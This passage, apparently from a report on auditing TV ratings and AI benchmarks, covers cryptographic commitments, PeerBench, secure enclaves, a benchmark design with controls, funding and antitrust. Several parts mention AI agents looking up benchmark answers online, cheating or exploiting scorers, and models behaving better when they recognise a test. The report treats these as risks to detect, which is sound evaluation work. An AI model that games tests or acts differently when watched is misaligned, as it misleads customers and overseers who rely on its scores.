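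A second panel is also only a limited check on bribery. Suppose two agencies each have 80,000 homes of equal weight, and a channel with a 0.05% rating is on in about 40 homes in each panel. The channel then adds 20 homes to its count in one panel through bribery. The standard error of the difference between the panels is √(40 + 40) ≈ 8.9 homes, so the gap of 20 is 2.2 standard errors. With hundreds of channels to compare, several honest ones would show gaps that large every week. Differences in the agencies' methods also create gaps, so a sudden change in the gap would be better evidence of bribery than its size.

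TRAI's proposal of several collecting companies and one published rating would work better here, with half as many homes. Suppose a single panel of 80,000 is divided at random among three companies. The channel is on in about 13.3 homes of each. If it again adds 20, all through one company's staff, that company's count rises to 33.3. The standard error of the difference between this company and the average of the other two is

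√(13.3 + 13.3/2) ≈ 4.5 homes,

so the gap is about 4.5 standard errors, which would almost never happen by luck. Customers would have no second rating to shop for, either. The three companies would have to work in the same towns, which costs more than giving each its own region, and a channel could escape the comparison by bribing homes through all three. It would then need accomplices in three companies instead of one.

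## Independent checks on AI benchmarks and usage figures

Customers can check whether the Media Rating Council has accredited the service that produced an American television rating. AI has no equivalent body. Developers publish many of the best-known scores themselves, and most outsiders who check those scores need a developer's permission, funding or both.

### Who checks AI scores

| Who checks | Who pays | Access to the model | Freedom to publish a bad result |
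|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own staff | The developer | Full | Only if the developer agrees |
| Leaderboard operators | Grants, investors or customers | Usually the same as a customer's, sometimes unreleased versions | Yes, but a developer can stop supplying unreleased versions |
| Independent evaluators | Developers or donors | Whatever the developer allows | Depends on the contract |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Mostly by agreement with the developer | Yes, within that agreement |
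| Standards bodies | Members, fees or governments | Seldom needed | They write rules and rarely judge a particular score |

Outside evaluation of the most advanced models usually happens because a developer has agreed to it or commissioned it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Some developers have withheld details of a model or given evaluators very little time. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from more demand for independent checks, but OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath fits their description.

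In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements have already begun over what these evaluators may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that, before a review starts, the contract give evaluators the same level of access as the developer's senior staff doing similar work. This would make it harder for a developer to cut off an evaluator who had found something worrying, but the evaluator would still need a separate right to publish.

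Government institutes don't need developers' fees, but some depend on other institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests by an international network of ten institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute that doesn't run the models can question a result but may be unable to repeat the test.

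AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, and that they be free to choose their methods and present their results. A 2025 international standard covers organisations that certify how companies manage AI, which is different from checking a benchmark score. Nobody yet accredits independent evaluators.

In the United States, Illinois and California have passed laws on independent checks of AI developers, but neither law requires anyone to check the programming scores that developers publish when they launch a model. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, but only of how they handle catastrophic risks. California's law, passed in September 2026, lets evaluators apply for official status but does not require developers to use them.

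### Who checks usage figures

Published usage figures get less scrutiny than benchmark scores. Neither OpenAI nor Google supplied an auditor's statement with the user counts they announced in 2025. A listed company's auditors check its revenue, but they don't normally give an opinion on user numbers. A developer may have paid for a private audit, but customers can't rely on one they haven't seen. Outside estimates such as Similarweb's are a rough check on the size of a figure, but they can't show which accounts a company counted.

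An audit would be fairly simple to design. The company would publish its definition of an active user, and the auditor would recount the total from the original logs, then investigate 1,000 of the counted accounts chosen at random. If 100 turned out to be bots or duplicates, the share among all counted accounts would probably be between 8% and 12%. Like any filter, the investigation would miss well-disguised bots, but it would catch invented customers like those of the student-finance company Frank. For token totals, the company would also need to publish whether text counts again when an agent rereads it.

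### How a commitment works

Several proposals for better benchmarks use cryptographic commitments, which let someone fix a test or a score without revealing it. Suppose a judge wants to give a model 83 out of 100 before learning which model it is:

1. The judge adds a long random string, called a salt, to the score.
2. A hash function turns the two into a short code, and the judge publishes the code.
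3. The organiser reveals the model's name.
4. The judge publishes the score and the salt, and anyone can run the hash function again to see whether the code matches.

The judge can't change the 83 to a 90 after step 2, because finding another score and salt with the same code is practically impossible. Without the salt, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched the code. An organiser can commit to a whole set of questions in the same way.

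In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) built this procedure for AI judges and stored the codes on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. To show why it was needed, they had seven models score answers written by three of the seven, with and without the writer's name shown. No model scored its own answers. The evidence of bias is weak, because on factual and subjective questions the scores differed significantly at the usual 5% level in 3 of 36 pairings of judge and writer, and chance alone would produce about two. Hiding the names is still sensible because it takes almost no effort.

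A commitment proves only that nobody changed something after a certain time. It doesn't stop these frauds:

- An organiser shows the questions to a favoured developer before the test.
- A developer commits to 27 versions of a model and reveals only the best.
- A judge recognises a model's style and commits to a dishonest score.
- A developer commits to one model and serves another.

Publishing every commitment in a numbered list would expose the 26 missing versions. The other three frauds need different controls.

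In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) add financial penalties. In their proposed leaderboard, test sponsors and developers put down deposits, independent computers run the models, and judges who don't know the models' names score the answers. A developer that withdraws a model loses that model's score. This rule would benefit a developer with a bad result if the design didn't also keep the full history public. Running the models on independent computers also seems to require sharing the models' files, which most leading developers won't do.

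Using more judges reduces random mistakes. If each judge is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of seven is wrong about 13% of the time and a majority of 21 about 3%. If the judges are similar AI models that favour the same kind of answer, adding more helps much less.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a leaderboard that can check what a model was trained on by comparing hashes of the training data with hashes of known texts. This could reveal exact copies of test questions but not rewritten ones, which have different hashes. The leaderboard doesn't check the scoring.

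### PeerBench, a test run by its users

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, want AI tests to resemble supervised exams. Their prototype, PeerBench, works like this:

1. A contributor writes a private test and a program to score it, and files a commitment to both.
2. The contributor puts the test to every registered model once, and keeps the answers and scores.
3. At least three randomly assigned reviewers see a small part of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
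4. The rating and the contributor's reputation determine how much the test counts.
5. The test stays in a pool until the server retires it, and PeerBench then publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews.

In the full design, participants also pay a deposit, which they lose for misconduct.

A test with average rating q from a contributor with reputation ρ has the weight

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)).

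This formula favors established contributors. If a contributor with a reputation of 200 submits a test that reviewers rate at −0.5, the test's weight is −0.35 + 0.6 = 0.25, so it still counts even though reviewers considered it bad. A newcomer with no reputation would need a rating of about 0.36 for the same weight. Wohnig and colleagues present the formula as an example that could change, and giving no weight to tests rated below zero would fix this problem.

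The reviewers' incentives are a bigger problem. PeerBench measures a reviewer's reputation by how closely their ratings follow the consensus, and it lets reviewers see each other's ratings of the same test. A reviewer can therefore build a good reputation by waiting and copying the others. Having reviewers commit to their ratings before they see anyone else's would help.

Contributors also run their own tests, so a contributor could pass the questions to a friend at an AI developer. PeerBench would look for contributors whose results differ from everyone else's, but an honest test of an unusual skill would stand out too.

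When a contributor tests a developer's current model, the developer sees the pool's questions and could train its next model on them. If the pool holds 100 tests and replaces ten a week, the next model's score is free of this advantage only after ten weeks. Testing all models on the same day with new questions avoids the problem, but developers must wait for the next date and somebody has to keep writing questions. PeerBench allows both methods and labels the scores, though the prototype prioritizes immediate testing.

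### A sealed exam and an encrypted computer

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an occasional exam modelled on the international olympiads for school pupils. Developers know the rules and time limits in advance, but not the questions or even the types of task. They submit a fixed version of their model before the questions are released. The organisers run every model with the same harness and publish the tasks, code and results. If they find a scoring error, they must disclose it and rerun every model.

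Nobody has run this exam yet, but there is evidence that new questions affect scores. Researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set, and some models scored up to 13% lower on the new problems.

Cruz and Aji propose separate lists for models that the organisers run themselves and models that stay on a developer's computers. A developer running its own model could secretly send difficult questions to a stronger one, and the organisers would see only the answers. The organisers could ask some questions twice to look for changes in the answers, but a developer that used the stronger model throughout would pass that check.

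In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried a technical solution using a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt its memory so that even the owner can't read it. The chips also sign a hash of the software they are running. The developer and the evaluator each check this hash, then send the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The software runs the test, releases only the results both sides agreed to release, and shuts down.

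In the pilot, the enclave held Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and safety questions that no model had seen. The questions came from the private reserve of MLCommons, an industry body that produces benchmarks. Staff at AVERI, an AI evaluation institute, judged the answers. Singapore's government institute ran a second test with its own questions.

An enclave protects the questions as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire. In the pilot, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model. Google's services also verified the enclave's signature, and AVERI couldn't inspect all of the model's software because some of it was proprietary. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits, and AVERI accepted them. Running the same test on another company's cloud would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. The test would also have to work for much larger models, which don't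 fit on the single graphics chip used in the pilot.

### Safeguards from the ratings business

Ratings bodies have learned to separate the people who choose the sample from those who process the data. The equivalent for AI would be for different organisations to write the tasks, run the models and publish the scores. The Google pilot did this in part. Such separation is still unusual. In four of the five existing types of benchmark that Wohnig and colleagues compared, a single team or company supplied the tasks.

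A register of attempts would need to number each version of a model, including private ones, before its first test. Chatbot Arena had no such public register when Meta tested 27 versions there.

For AI agents, keeping raw records means keeping full transcripts and the exact versions of the harness and tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard keeps some of these records. Its repair log lists 29 visits by agents to online copies of a benchmark they were taking. Yang and colleagues could confirm four leaks because they had dated versions of the code. For other set-ups, they could neither confirm nor rule out a leak because records were missing.

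Rotating test questions is the safeguard that the AI field has adopted most readily. LiveBench, a benchmark run by a research team, replaces questions monthly and publishes them after use.

Annual audits are rarer. Yang and colleagues' audit was a single academic project, and the yearly audits in Illinois will not cover ordinary benchmarks. An annual audit would have to rerun a sample of results and check whether the operator followed its own rules.

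Published sanctions require someone with the power to impose them. A leaderboard's operators could remove a score or exclude a developer for a year, and publish the reasons. After the dispute over Llama 4, Chatbot Arena's operators released evidence and changed their policy, which was closer to a public reprimand than a sanction. Evaluators should face sanctions too, and Kalkar and colleagues propose withdrawing official status from those whose work is repeatedly deficient.

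### A benchmark from commissioning to publication

Suppose a group of companies plans a benchmark of 400 tasks to find out which AI agents can do office work, such as correcting invoices and arranging travel.

| Step | Control | Fraud it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | A fund pays the task writers and the operator, and no developer chooses them | A developer pays for a friendly test or gets the answers |
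| Writing | Writers with no ties to developers produce 600 tasks, and reviewers remove faulty ones before any model runs | Someone deletes tasks that a favoured model failed |
| Sealing | The operator publishes a commitment to the tasks, scoring code and rules, and a public lottery then picks 400 tasks | Someone changes the test or selects tasks to suit a model |
| Entry | Each developer enters one numbered version, and withdrawn entries stay on the list | A developer tests many versions and shows the best |
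| Running | The operator gives every model the same tools, time and number of attempts, and records all internet access | A developer uses extra attempts, or an agent looks up answers |
| Scoring | Judges don't see the models' names and commit to their scores, and cheating counts as failure | A judge favours a model, or a model profits from exploiting the scorer |
| Publication | All scores appear on a date fixed in advance, with any reply from the developer | A developer delays or suppresses a bad result |
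| Audit | The operator publishes the tasks, salts and transcripts, and an auditor reruns a sample | The operator alters results or hides deletions |

The reviewers could start with an automated audit like the one by Wang and colleagues, which would cost about $360 for 600 tasks.

The lottery must happen after the operator publishes the commitment. If the operator knew the winning numbers first, it could arrange the tasks so that the lottery picked the ones it wanted. The lottery also makes a leak less valuable, since a writer who sells 30 tasks can expect at most about 20 of them to be in the test.

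Reading transcripts takes the most work. If a model cheats on 16 of its 400 tasks, an auditor who reads 40 transcripts chosen at random has an 82% chance of seeing at least one case. Reading 100 raises this to 99%. Both figures assume the auditor recognises cheating. After finding one case, the auditor should read all 400, because a sample doesn't identify every score that needs correcting.

Under this plan, a developer that keeps its model on its own computers can still substitute a different one, so its score should carry a warning unless the test runs in a secure enclave. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Finally, 400 tasks are too few to distinguish models of similar ability.

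### Who loses from an inflated score

Advertisers support audits because they overpay when ratings are too high. In AI, the closest equivalent is a business that buys a model for its score and gets worse results than expected. But a large customer can test models on its own work. If it spends $10 million a year on a model and a misleading score would waste 5% of that, a $50,000 private test is worthwhile because it could prevent a $500,000 loss. After running that test, the customer has little reason to pay for a public benchmark.

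A company that spends $50,000 a year would lose only $2,500 at the same rate, too little to justify paying for its own test, but ten thousand such companies would lose $25 million between them. Advertisers solved this problem through trade associations. AI customers could do the same, or buy through insurers and large resellers that test models for them.

Many users may not care enough about scores to join. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight researchers. Seven chose models mainly on other people's recommendations, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. Eight researchers aren't typical of business customers, but word of mouth probably matters in companies too.

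Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a fall that Pardasani and Singh attribute to benchmark claims by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The low training cost that DeepSeek reported probably mattered at least as much. Investors can lose heavily from false figures, but those who already own shares in a developer benefit from inflated scores until someone exposes them.

Developers lose customers when a competitor has an inflated score, and they have the expertise to expose it, as Cohere's researchers did with Chatbot Arena. But like broadcasters, they also have a reason to inflate their own scores.

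Tests of dangerous abilities have no equivalent of the advertiser. If a developer understates what its model can do, the people harmed may never have bought anything from it. Public money or compulsory fees are therefore a better way to fund these tests than voluntary subscriptions. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a fund whose administrator assigns and pays the evaluators. They compare the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The fund would stop developers from switching evaluators in this way. But its administrator would have great power over evaluators, so it would need protection from politicians and developers.

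### What secrecy costs

Secrecy hides a benchmark's mistakes from outside researchers, and those mistakes can change how models compare. Two models made the same number of errors on a public mathematics benchmark, but after researchers corrected the benchmark's mistakes, one model made eight times as many errors as the other. Poor tests are also common. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, slightly under half of which came with no evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

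Small developers lose more than large ones when test questions are kept secret, because they use public questions to find out why a model fails and can't afford to write thousands of their own. Fees for each official test would add to their costs. Wohnig and colleagues propose publishing retired questions for practice and using public money to help academic teams pay the fees. Cruz and Aji's exam would give one advantage to small developers that release their models' files, because the organisers could run those models themselves and offer greater assurance about the results.

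*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer design, is already partly secret. Researchers can apply for access to most of its questions, but the answers are encrypted. A model must also be tested on a private set of questions before it can appear on the leaderboard. Researchers can study the kind of question used, while a model that has memorised the available questions should do worse on the private set.

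### Antitrust and a joint evaluation body

Competing developers that set up an evaluation body together could face antitrust claims. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for a coordinated slowdown. Leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him on 12 September, the day it was published.

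The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They would have to prove an agreement, and public statements of support aren't necessarily one. Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust problem in the essay and suggested that the US government mediate or at least enable talks between the companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether existing law allows competitors to cooperate on AI safety or regulators need to give clearer guidance, according to the Chamber's *Antitrust* page. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of the Biden administration. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the two agencies asked for views on new guidance in February 2026. When the Chamber asked its experts about that update, several wanted the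 agencies to restore safe harbours, which describe cooperation that regulators would not normally challenge.

A joint evaluation body is easier to defend under American antitrust law than a joint slowdown. Courts are usually hostile to competitors who agree to supply less, but they weigh the benefits of a common standard against any harm to competition. One benefit would be better information for customers choosing between models. The legal risk increases if members agree not to release any model that fails the test, because the body would then be restricting supply. It also increases if large developers write rules that a small competitor can't afford to meet, or refuse to test its models.

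The body could reduce these risks by admitting any developer on the same published terms, giving customers and independent experts most of the votes, and leaving each developer to decide what to do about its score. It could also ask the Justice Department to review the plan, as American broadcasters did in 1964, though a favourable letter wouldn't prevent a private lawsuit like the one in September. The body's staff would have to keep the results of unreleased models from its members, since a developer that saw a rival's scores could work out how strong the rival's next model was and when it might be released.
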